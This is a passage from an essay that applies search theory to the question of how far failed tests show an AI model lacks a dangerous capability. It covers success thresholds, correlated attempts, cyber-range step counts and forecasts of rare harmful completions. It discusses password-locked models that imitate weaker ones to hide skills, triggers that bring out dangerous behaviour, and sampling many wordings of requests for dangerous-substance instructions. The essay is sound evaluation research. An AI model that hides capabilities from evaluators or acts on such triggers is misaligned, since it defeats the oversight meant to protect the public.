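McFadyen and colleagues also had to pick a threshold. To exclude lucky successes, they counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. By that rule, a task that a model solves 50% of the time has an 81% chance of counting, and one it solves 10% of the time has an 8% chance.

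The worked example shows how the choice of threshold affects the residual probability. Let one unit of effort be 100 attempts. The detection function 1 − exp(−z) then almost exactly describes a model that succeeds 1% of the time once the evaluator uses the right method. Suppose the evaluator is unsure of the success rate and divides the 0.30 equally among rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1%. The evaluator follows the same plan as before, with 114 attempts using prompting, 63 using the scaffold and 23 using fine-tuning, and all 200 fail.

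| Success rate with the right method | Probability before testing | Probability after 200 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 10% | 0.9% |
| 1% or more | 20% | 6.5% |
| 0.1% or more | 30% | 17.4% |

An evaluator could report any figure in the last column as the residual probability. The test has nearly ruled out that the model succeeds often, but it has barely lowered the probability that the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

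One way to choose between the rows is to consider a particular user. A user who knows the right method has a 1% chance of success with 10 attempts and a 13% chance with 1,000, averaged over everything the evaluator still considers possible. This approach doesn't require a threshold for the success rate, but someone has to decide which user to worry about.

### When attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true in real evaluations. An evaluator may reach 300 attempts by trying ten tasks 30 times each, and each task has its own success rate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that repeated attempts at a task can have different outcomes, but the task's underlying probability of success stays the same.

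Suppose a model always solves 10% of tasks and never solves the rest. With a 10% chance of success on each, 300 independent attempts would almost never all fail. But if an evaluator picks ten tasks at random and spreads the 300 attempts over them, there is a 35% chance that the model can solve none of the ten, in which case every attempt fails. Repeated attempts at the same task always give the same result, so the evaluator has only ten independent observations. Ten failures give an upper bound of 26% on the share of tasks the model can solve, while 300 independent failures would give 1%.

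Developers also count attempts in different ways. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares some of their published results. OpenAI counted repeated runs on a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, and the model could try each one 30 times. In a report on Gemini, Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, with 5 to 30 attempts depending on the challenge. None of these counts can simply replace n in the formula.

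Attempts may also share a hidden cause. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) imagine a campaign of attacks in which every attempt succeeds if a hidden factor is present, which has probability r, and fails otherwise. If the attack has two stages, an evaluator who assumes independence would calculate that two attempts, one at each stage, complete it with probability r², but the true probability is r. With r at 10%, the evaluator would underestimate the risk tenfold. A hidden factor can also make the user less dangerous than the formula suggests, because the attempts all succeed or fail together, so a thousand are no more likely to produce a success than one.

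Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues focus mainly on tasks with several milestones, which evaluators often test separately because complete successes are rare. Their example has four milestones and ten failures at each. They calculate how many attempts an attacker could make before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the attacker back to the start, but only 10 if the attacker keeps the milestones already passed. The test results are the same in both cases, so an evaluator can't tell which limit applies without knowing how much progress an attacker loses after a failure. Both limits also assume that the model does no better in a real attack than it did from the prepared starting points, which evaluators can't check from the test alone.

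### More attempts, more solved problems

FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the research organisation Epoch AI gave five models one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four resolved none.

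Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, less systematically and often with larger budgets. Over all its attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures.

| Conjecture | Attempts that resolved it | Cost of each resolution |
|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Whether Astra can resolve #74 depends on how much it may spend, whereas a lost object is either found or not. The six successes on #74 cost $47, $84, $150, $183, $218 and $271, so a limit of $100 would have let only two of them finish. The limit can also be arbitrary. Astra disproved conjecture #1, which Erdős posed in 1931, during the benchmark run, but Epoch did not count the result because it had metered the spending at another model's prices and the attempt had actually cost $405.

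Epoch also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and all failed. That is about three attempts per conjecture, and three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63% on that conjecture. If Astra's true rate on #548 is one in three, three attempts at it would all fail 30% of the time. Pooling all 172 attempts would lower the upper bound to 1.7%, but only if the attempts were independent and had the same success rate.

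By October 29, 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). At least five of the 17 must be among the 56 that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve. Astra's failures on those problems therefore can't be explained by the problems being beyond everyone's reach, though Astra might still not have solved them with more attempts.

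Epoch spent over $220,000 on all its attempts with Astra, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Astra resolved two and a half times as many conjectures for about 11 times the cost, though the extra attempts also showed how consistently it could resolve #74 and #126.

### Evidence before the first success

Because capabilities come in degrees, it is harder to show that a model lacks one. But evaluators can also learn from a model's failures, some of which show that it is getting close to succeeding. Search theory has no equivalent, since a sweep that misses a wreck doesn't show how close it came.

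Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make use of this for requests that a model normally refuses. If one samples a single answer, the result is only that the model complied or did not. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a researcher with access to those probabilities can measure how close a given wording of the request came to working, even when the chance is tiny. Jones and colleagues call this the wording's elicitation probability, p. They convert it to a score,

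ψ = −log(−log p),

because extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores: the logarithm of the share of wordings that score above ψ falls roughly in a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extend it to predict the highest score in a much larger one.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written wordings for each. They used 100 to 1,000 wordings to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000, testing two Claude models and the base versions of both. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses must have been very large. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error here. The method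 underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these forecasts were about the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 full answers per wording and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best wording would work more than half the time.

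The method depends on test wordings coming from the same distribution as users' wordings. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ, and they note that adversaries may adapt their requests to the model. Jo and Wilson found the same gap in measurement, since nobody knows the distribution of phrasings. Sampling full answers also takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the compute needed by steering a copy of the model towards harmful answers and then correcting for the steering. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* lists estimating such small probabilities among the research problems AISI wants people to work on.

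A model can also partly succeed at a long task by finishing it in only some attempts. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, on which a complete attack takes 32 steps and, by its estimate, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts (95% confidence interval 7% to 65%). A newer checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 (26% to 88%). If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of at least three successes would still appear about a quarter of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported 2 of 10 and AISI's later post gives 3 of 10, a difference of one run that moves the estimated success rate by ten percentage points.

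The number of completed steps is more informative. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, never finished but averaged 16.

Step counts can give an early warning of a serious threat. Suppose each step succeeds with the same probability and the attempt ends at the first failure. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes all 32 only 3% of the time, so ten attempts will probably (71%) include no complete attack, even though the model averages almost nine steps. If the success rate per step rises to 96%, the average doubles to between 17 and 18, and the chance of finishing rises to 27%. An evaluator who records steps can therefore notice the threat developing in the first model, when one who records only complete attacks would probably see nothing.

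A failed attempt can therefore raise the probability that a capability is present or soon will be. In the worked example, every failure lowers that probability, because the detection function doesn't account for an attempt getting as far as step 31 before it fails.

But the steps a model completes are weak evidence about different kinds of steps that it never reaches. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's second simulated network, which involves industrial control systems. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. The newer checkpoint later finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

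## Elicitation methods miss capabilities and can also create them

The third assumption is that the searcher knows the detection function and that looking does not create the object. Neither part is reliable for elicitation. Evaluators seldom know how likely a prompt or a fine-tuning run is to reveal a capability the model already has. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so a success may show a skill that the evaluator has just taught it.

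### A sensor of unknown power

The first problem also arises at sea, where a sonar may perform worse than its maker promised. In *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width*, Richardson and Belkin (1972) worked out how to search for a stationary target when the sensor's power is fixed but unknown. They measured power by sweep width, which is roughly the width of the strip a sensor effectively covers as it moves, and gave it its own prior. A failed search then makes the searcher less confident both that the target is in the area they searched and that the sensor works well.

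Richardson and Belkin described the doubt about the sensor with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. If the average detection rate is 1 per unit of effort, the probability of missing a target that is present after effort z becomes

(1 + z/ν)^(−ν),

where a small ν means a lot of doubt. As ν grows, the formula approaches the exp(−z) of a sensor whose power is known. With ν = 1, two units of effort miss the target 33% of the time instead of 14%. Eight units miss it 11% of the time instead of 0.03%, so doubt about the sensor matters most in exactly those long searches that would otherwise be the most reassuring.

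Doubt about the sensor also changes where to look. Richardson and Belkin claimed that it makes the best plan spread outwards more slowly. A later technical note, *On the Rate of Expansion of Gamma Search Plans*, corrected this claim, stating that doubt slows the spread only after the search has failed for some time and can speed it up before then. The first failures lower the searcher's confidence in both the sensor and the spot, so searching there again quickly becomes less worthwhile. After many failures, the searcher believes the sensor is poor, so further failures give little reason to move on.

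In the worked example, two units of failed prompting left a residual probability of 0.196. That assumed a detection rate of 1. Suppose instead that prompting is equally likely to have a rate of 1 or 0.1, and that the evaluator doesn't know which. Two units then miss a capability that prompting could reveal with probability

0.5 exp(−2) + 0.5 exp(−0.2) = 0.477,

so M = 0.5 × 0.477 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.739, and the residual probability is 0.240. It would take about 13 units of prompting to get it down to 0.196.

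Treating the average rate, 0.55, as if it were known gives 0.222, which is too low. The error is always in this direction, because a sensor that is worse than average raises the chance of a miss by more than one that is better by the same amount lowers it.

The evaluator learns very little about prompting. The probability that prompting has the higher rate falls from 50% to 47%, since the most likely explanation of the failure is still that there was nothing for prompting to find. If someone later showed that the model did have the capability, and that a prompt could reveal it, that probability should drop to 14%. Past cases where elicitation missed a capability are therefore worth collecting, because evaluators can learn much more about the methods from them than from an ordinary clean result.

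The best plan now begins with the scaffold, because initial effort there finds the capability at a rate of 0.3, compared with 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 for prompting. The best split of two units of effort is about 0.81 for prompting, 0.80 for the scaffold and 0.39 for fine-tuning. This split leaves a residual probability of 0.208, whereas the evaluator who trusted all three methods calculated 0.170.

### The beacons of Air France 447

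On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic with 228 people on board. From its last known position and the time of its last message, French investigators calculated that the wreck had to lie within a circle of 40 nautical miles. Each flight recorder carried a beacon that should have sounded on contact with water. Two ships listened for the beacons for 31 days, until the batteries had probably run out, and heard nothing. Sonar searches of the seabed in August 2009 and in April and May 2010 also failed.

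The investigators then asked a team of search theorists for a new map. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) allowed for the possibility that the silent beacons had failed. They used earlier crashes to estimate a 0.8 chance that a single beacon survives. They gave the ships a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within range, and went no higher because estimates based on manufacturers' specifications and operators' opinions had tended to be optimistic in past searches.

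If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships would have heard at least one with probability 0.92. If the beacons sat so close together that a crash would destroy both or neither, the probability was only 0.72. Stone and colleagues gave the second case three times the weight of the first, which gave 0.77. The ships heard neither beacon, so the probability of every place they had covered was multiplied by 0.23.

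The analysts still had doubts about the beacons, so they made a second map assuming that both were dead. In 2011 the searchers found the wreck after a week. It was in an area that the second map rated as highly likely and that the ships had thoroughly covered in 2009. When investigators recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a fully charged battery, it made no sound.

So the beacons caused much of the delay, though the team had allowed for their failure from the start. Stone and colleagues think that a non-Bayesian plan for the 2010 search also delayed the discovery by up to a year. They write that a joint distribution over beacon failure and wreck location would have handled their doubts better than a second map. It would have been useful because, by their figures, silence raised the chance that both beacons were dead from 16% to 70% if the wreck lay in the area the ships had covered.

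### Measuring a method on hidden capabilities

The sonar crews kept finding small things such as oil drums on the seabed, which confirmed that the sonar was working. Evaluators can run a similar check by hiding a capability in a model and seeing which methods find it. A model deliberately trained to have a known property is called a model organism.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing or wrong. For one task, a seven-billion-parameter model that could program well learned to imitate the poor code of a one-billion-parameter model. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

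Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well on most tasks. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. On a fourth task, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, the model fine-tuned on reference explanations still performed much worse than it did when given the password.

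Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, worked less well. The locked models outperformed Llama but often stayed far below what they could do with the password, however many demonstrations they got. Greenblatt and colleagues say that this weakens the conclusions of an Anthropic evaluation of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The result also suggests that human demonstrations may not fully elicit capabilities that exceed what people can demonstrate.

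An evaluator who has no demonstrations but can recognise a good answer can use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. In the simplest version, called expert iteration, the model answered 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining errors. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that hardly ever produced a correct answer to reward.

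In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods. They built ordinary password-locked models and a tougher kind trained with circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability from both kinds of model, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning unlocked the tougher kind. The same prompting methods can therefore have a high detection rate on one task and a rate close to zero on another.

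If an evaluator hides a capability in 20 models and a method finds it every time, the method may still miss up to 14% of such capabilities, by the same 95% bound that applies to a run of failures. This is good enough for many purposes, but the bound only covers capabilities that resemble the hidden ones.

Naturally hidden capabilities could easily be harder to find than password-locked ones, because a model may fail to show them for messier reasons than a missing password. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained most of their models to be good at the task before locking them, so the hidden skill was probably unusually easy to bring out. The weak behaviour was an imitation of the strong behaviour, which gave reinforcement learning something to build on. The locks seem rather flimsy, since in two of four tasks, fine-tuning the locked model on a few of the weak model's bad answers made it slightly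 better.

To see how much the locking method mattered, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch on the toy task of applying a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. Unlocking models that had been locked throughout training took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned the skill first and been locked afterwards. All the models eventually unlocked, with few demonstrations overall.

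Natural capabilities could also be easier to find, at least by prompting. A locked model has been deliberately trained so that ordinary prompts don't elicit the capability. In the multiple-choice task, it learned to answer badly even though the prompt contained a correctly answered example. A model that merely happens to do better with a different wording has had no such training.

A method's success on model organisms overestimates how well fine-tuning will work on other models and may underestimate how well prompting will. I would put more weight on the failures. If a method can't recover a capability that the evaluator knows is there, then the fact that it finds no others is only weak evidence that none exist.

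### Failures with a common cause

If several methods miss the same capability independently, their chances of missing it can be multiplied. Three methods that each miss it 30% of the time would then all miss it 2.7% of the time, and three failures would lower the probability that the model has the capability from 0.30 to 0.011.

Now suppose that something defeats all three methods in 20% of cases, and that in the remaining cases each misses 12.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each method still misses 30% of the time overall, but all three miss together about 20% of the time, so three failures lower the prior only to 0.080. Failures by further methods with the same weakness cannot lower it below 0.079.

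Stone and colleagues ran into this with the first search for Flight 447. Aircraft and ships looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any. To calculate the chance of such a long failure, the team multiplied the chances of missing the debris on each leg of each flight. They thought the result was too unlikely to be believed, and suspected that the search had been ineffective for some reason they didn't know. They therefore set the probability of a miss at

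0.7 + 0.3q,

where q is the product of the separate chances. However small q is, the probability of a miss stays above 0.7. The 0.7 was a subjective estimate, but setting it to zero would have been a subjective estimate too, and a worse one.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried several forms of reinforcement learning, including expert iteration and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. All of these depend on the model sometimes producing a better answer by chance. If it never does, they all fail from this common cause, so three such failures are in effect one piece of evidence.

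Fine-tuning on demonstrations doesn't require the model to produce a correct answer by chance, so it complements methods that do. It fails when the demonstrations are bad. An evaluator with a limited budget should prefer two methods that fail for different reasons to four that fail for the same reason, even if each of the four is somewhat better on its own. Model organisms can also help evaluators choose such methods, provided that researchers publish which methods failed on each model and not only each method's average score.

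Successes in elicitation also have common causes. In one experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues gave each subject area its own password, then fine-tuned the model on examples from a single area. This usually unlocked the other areas as well. Finding ten capabilities this way would be less impressive than it sounds, because the same training could have unlocked them all. This shared effect still helps evaluators, who don't need demonstrations of every dangerous skill to learn something about all of them.

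### When fine-tuning teaches the skill

Search theory can account for false alarms. *Modeling and analysis of exhaustive probabilistic search* (Chung and Silvestrini, 2014) covers a searcher whose detector sometimes reports a target that isn't there. The searcher updates the probability that the area contains a target after every report, and declares the target present or absent when that probability crosses a threshold. A lucky answer to a test question fits this model well, because the evaluator can reduce such false alarms by checking the reasoning or asking again.

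A skill that comes from fine-tuning does not fit the lost-object analogy, because checking the model after training will only confirm that it has the skill. The evaluator wants to know whether the model had the skill before training.

In the worked example, the capability is present with probability 0.30, and 0.2 of that, or 0.06, belongs to the case in which only fine-tuning reveals it. Suppose the evaluator fine-tunes for long enough to be sure of revealing the capability in that case. In every other case, there is a probability t that the training teaches the skill from scratch. If the fine-tuned model succeeds, the probability that the original model had the capability is

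(0.06 + 0.24t) / (0.06 + 0.94t).

If t = 0, a success raises the probability to 1. If t = 0.1, a success raises it to 0.55, and if t = 0.5, to 0.34, which is barely above the evaluator's starting probability. A failure lowers the probability to 0.255 for any t below 1.

Password-locked models can't be used to estimate t. Greenblatt and colleagues chose them partly because they are built to have the capability, which removes the doubt about whether fine-tuning has elicited a skill or taught it again. Experiments on these models can measure how often fine-tuning misses a capability but not how often it creates one.

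The amount of training needed is a clue to whether training revealed a capability or created it, as Harding and Sharadin noted. In most of Greenblatt and colleagues' tasks, 512 demonstrations were not much better than four, and four examples are too few to teach a model to program. The evaluator could also give the same training to a comparable model that lacks the skill. If that model learns it equally fast, the first model's success is little evidence that it already had the skill.

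### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Reinforcement learning shows a model no demonstrations, so it might reveal skills without teaching them. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this is roughly what happens when a program checks the answers and rewards the correct ones. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual problems, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models did better with many. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Few of these successes seem to have been lucky guesses. On another benchmark, an original model produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25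 hardest problems it solved. Training a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, did extend the range of problems it could solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, though they leave open whether much more training would change this.

Critics say the test with many attempts is biased against finding new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model which solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it in 256, so further training on that problem can't improve the score and can only make the answers less varied. Some problems that their model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more problems stopped being solvable, which hid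 the gain. When they trained only on problems with no successes so far, the score at 256 attempts rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, give the most striking counterexample. They invented puzzles in a programming language that no model could have seen, and a small model solved none of them in 128 attempts. After two stages of reinforcement learning, it solved nearly all of them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It proposes that reinforcement learning builds new combinations of skills if the model already has the component skills, and otherwise only amplifies what is there.

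Both results can be right, because Yue and colleagues describe what the usual training does, while Sun and colleagues show that other training can do more. Sun and colleagues themselves say that the outcome depends on the rewards, the data and the difficulty of the task.

The disagreement is also partly about how reliably a model must succeed to count as having an ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that success on a long chain of reasoning, as on AISI's 32-step attack, depends steeply on the success rate per step. If training raises that rate from 60% to 95% on a chain of 20 steps, the model goes from completing the chain about once in 27,000 attempts to about once in three. This could be called a new ability or an old one that has become reliable. Either way, a user with a few dozen attempts would almost certainly fail before the training and almost certainly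 succeed after it.

Sun and colleagues' experiment poses a separate problem for the search formulas. Rewarding only complete solutions failed because the model produced none. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. They then switched to rewarding complete solutions, and for about 450 training steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles before its success rate rose sharply.

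The function 1 − exp(−z) has the opposite shape, with the largest gains at the start. An evaluator who used it would have become steadily more pessimistic during those 450 steps and might well have stopped just before the breakthrough. The rule of putting effort wherever the next unit is most productive fails here, as it did in Iida's two-cell example. Modeling this case would require a detection function that stays flat and then jumps, but nobody knows in advance where the jump will be, or whether there is one.

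Whether such a breakthrough counts as finding a dangerous capability depends on what access people will have to the model. If users can only send prompts, a skill that the evaluator had to teach is not a risk from that model. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can repeat the training, so whether the skill was there before matters much less than how much training it takes. Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only a single demonstration, which almost anyone could supply. The 450 steps in Sun and colleagues' experiment amount to about 350,000 sampled answers at their standard settings, and the training also required a reward scheme that someone had to devise first.

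## The list of possible elicitation methods has no known end

Teams that search for people missing on land draw a search area, divide it into segments and give each segment a probability. They also reserve some probability for "the rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the area. Each unsuccessful search of a segment raises this probability. If it rises far enough, they can enlarge the area, because the land outside it can be searched in the same way.

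An evaluator has a list of prompts, scaffolds, tool sets and training recipes rather than a map of all the places to search, and cannot always add to the list. The method that would reveal a capability may be one that nobody has thought of.

### Long lists, endless lists and unknown methods

Some lists are finite but far too long to work through. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens. Random sampling can still bound the average success rate. If an evaluator draws 300 of these prompts at random and all of them fail, the 95% upper bound on that rate is 1%, however many prompts there are. But an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and a 1% success rate would mean that 10^498 of them do.

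Other lists are infinite, such as the list of scaffolds, because a scaffold is a program and programs can be of any length. An evaluator can handle an infinite list by giving less and less weight to later entries. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) considers an evaluator who probes a system in one situation at a time, where each situation has a known weight. In the worst case, the error after m probes is half the total weight of the situations not yet probed. If each scaffold is half as likely as the one before to be the right one, the first ten hold 99.9% of the weight. If the i-th scaffold's weight is instead proportional to 1/i², it takes about 600 scaffolds to reach the same figure.

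Settings that vary continuously, such as the strength of activation steering, are harder to test. Neighbouring strengths usually have similar effects, though, so an evaluator can space the tests out as a ship spaces its sonar tracks. Liu's model is too pessimistic for most real settings. In it, the result at one setting gives no information about the settings next to it, so no finite number of probes reduces the worst-case error at all.

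None of this helps with methods that nobody has conceived, as distinct from known methods that people haven't tried. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), which compares ways to make models reveal information they have learned to conceal, lists truthfulness steering among the promising methods it leaves out. The next evaluator can give truthfulness steering a weight and try it. For methods nobody has conceived, the evaluator can only set aside a single weight for "something else".

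### What an unlisted method does to the calculation

Bayes' rule can handle this weight. If only an unlisted method would reveal the capability, the listed methods miss it with probability 1. Suppose that, in the worked example, a quarter of the weight belongs to unlisted methods, and prompting, the scaffold and fine-tuning keep their proportions within the other three quarters. The probability of missing a capability that is present is then

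M = 0.25 + 0.375 exp(−z_1) + 0.225 exp(−z_2) + 0.15 exp(−z_3).

The best way to split two units of effort is the same as before, but the residual probability afterwards is 0.207 instead of 0.170. With unlimited effort on the listed methods, M falls to 0.25 and the residual probability to

0.30 × 0.25 / (0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70) = 0.075 / 0.775 = 0.097.

*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) proves that if an object is somewhere on the map, the best search plan's chance of finding it approaches 1 as the search continues. But if a list of elicitation methods leaves out the ones that would reveal a latent capability, spending more time on that list won't find it.

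The stopping rule also becomes easier to misread. When finding the capability averted a loss equal to 100 units of effort, the evaluator stopped after 7.7 units with a residual probability of 0.03. With a quarter of the weight on unlisted methods, the same rule stops the search after 6.5 units, at 0.124. The evaluator stops sooner despite the higher residual probability because further effort with the known methods would find little.

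Unlisted methods account for 0.094 of that 0.124, so the evaluator could try to invent a new method instead of stopping. If an unlisted method that works exists, this is worthwhile when one unit of effort has more than about an 11% chance of producing it. Search theory cannot estimate that chance, because a detection function describes an existing sensor.

All these figures depend on the invented weight of one quarter for unlisted methods. If that weight were 10%, the lowest possible residual probability would be 0.041, and if it were 50%, 0.176. The search gives the evaluator little evidence about which weight is right. Suppose the evaluator considers 10% and 50% equally likely and then exhausts every listed method. The chance that all of them fail is 0.73 if the weight is 10% and 0.85 if it is 50%, so their failure raises the probability of the larger weight only from 50% to 54%. More testing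 with the listed methods can't raise it further.

Searchers at sea also have to supply a prior. *On the nonexistence of a genuinely optimal solution to the search problem* (2023) argues that the search problem has no frequentist solution, and that a team may be able to improve on a plan from even the most advanced planning software. But planners at sea have relevant records, and Stone and colleagues could use those of earlier crashes to estimate how often a beacon survives. The nearest equivalent for elicitation would be a record of how often outsiders got a model to do something its evaluators had failed to elicit. Evaluators could then at least replace a guess with a frequency, though it would come from older models and other evaluators.

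### What finite tests can certify

A guarantee that needs no prior would be better. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) works out when a finite number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. The paper defines a task as a distribution of questions and a rule for scoring the answers, and a capability as any quantity that depends only on how the model's scores are distributed on the tasks in the family. Examples are the model's average error on every task and its highest average error on any task.

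The evaluator may ask any question, including ones outside the family, and may choose each question based on earlier answers. The evaluator may not retrain the model or look inside it. The evaluation succeeds if, for every model in the class under consideration, the estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ.

Their positive results are about averages. Suppose people will use the model in m environments, such as hospitals, schools and law firms, each with its own distribution of questions. The evaluator wants to estimate the model's average error in every environment to within ε. If the environments have no questions in common, results from one give no information about another, and the number of tests has to grow in proportion to m/ε². Estimating only the error in the worst environment takes no fewer tests.

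When the environments do share questions, the evaluator can draw all the test questions from a single distribution q. To estimate the error in environment i, they weight the result on each question z by p_i(z)/q(z), which is how much more common the question is in that environment than in the test. Large weights make the estimate noisy. The noise depends on

χ²(p_i‖q) = the average, under q, of (p_i/q − 1)².

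The evaluator chooses q so that the largest of these values, over all the environments, is as small as possible. Call that smallest value V. Wu and colleagues show that a number of tests proportional to

(1 + V) log(m/δ) / ε²

is enough to estimate the error in every environment at once.

With 1,000 environments that share no questions, V is 999. If each environment draws evenly from its own half of a common pool, the weights are all 0 or 2 and V is at most 1, so the formula requires 500 times fewer tests. The number of tests then depends on the number of environments only through its logarithm, and Wu and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable. They also prove that an evaluator who samples from a fixed q must run more tests as V grows, provided that no environment gives far more weight than q does to very rare questions. Whether this holds without that condition is an open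 problem.

Infinitely many environments are manageable too, as long as a finite set of them approximates the rest. In one example, there is an environment for every possible bias of a coin, and each question is a string of k flips. The number of tests needed grows only a little faster than the square root of k. None of these results assumes anything about the model.

Someone worried about a dangerous capability usually wants to know whether *any* input brings it out, and Wu and colleagues prove an impossibility result relevant to this question. Inputs are strings of n bits, and the evaluator has to estimate, to within M, how many of the 2^n possible inputs the model fails on. No evaluator can do this with probability 2/3 for every model if the number of tests times (2M + 1) is at most a quarter of 2^n.

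The proof uses a coin toss to choose between a perfect model and one that fails on a randomly placed block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs. The tests hit the block with probability at most 1/4. If they miss it, the evaluator sees no failures from either model, and any number they report is off by more than M for one of the two. The evaluator is therefore wrong with probability at least 3/8, which exceeds the permitted 1/3.

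With 64-bit inputs and a block of 2,001 inputs, a billion tests have about a one in ten million chance of hitting the block. Assuming the model is simple does not help, since the faulty model only has to check whether its input lies between two numbers. The impossibility holds even if the evaluator runs more tests than there are symbols in a complete description of the model.

If the block contains inputs that trigger dangerous behaviour instead of errors, the faulty model closely resembles the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues. An evaluator who initially assigned a probability of 0.30 to having such a model would still assign 0.30, to six decimal places, after a billion clean tests. But Greenblatt and colleagues often unlocked their models by fine-tuning, and the theorem only limits what evaluators can learn by asking a model questions without changing it.

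Wu and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows the entire family of tasks, and leave partly known families to future work. Even their results on averages depend on this assumption, because the weights p_i(z)/q(z) make sense only if q can produce every question that occurs in any environment. If an unlisted environment contains questions that q never produces, χ²(p_i‖q) is infinite for that environment, and the guarantee does not cover it. Their theory therefore gives the number of tests a known list requires, but not how much weight an evaluator should give to whatever is missing from the list.

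### Estimating the unseen from rare finds

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have missed. One of their tools is the Good-Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good credited to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma codes. If n random draws include f_1 species that turned up exactly once, the chance that the next draw is a new species is about

f_1 / n.

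Species that turned up once were nearly missed, so they indicate how many others were missed altogether.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this estimator to fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to find bugs. The different paths that inputs take through the program are the species. In one trial, on a library that reads image files, 447 paths had occurred exactly once after 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred once, and the chance was below 1 in a million. No input had crashed the program, so any crash would take a new path, and the chance of a new path is therefore an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

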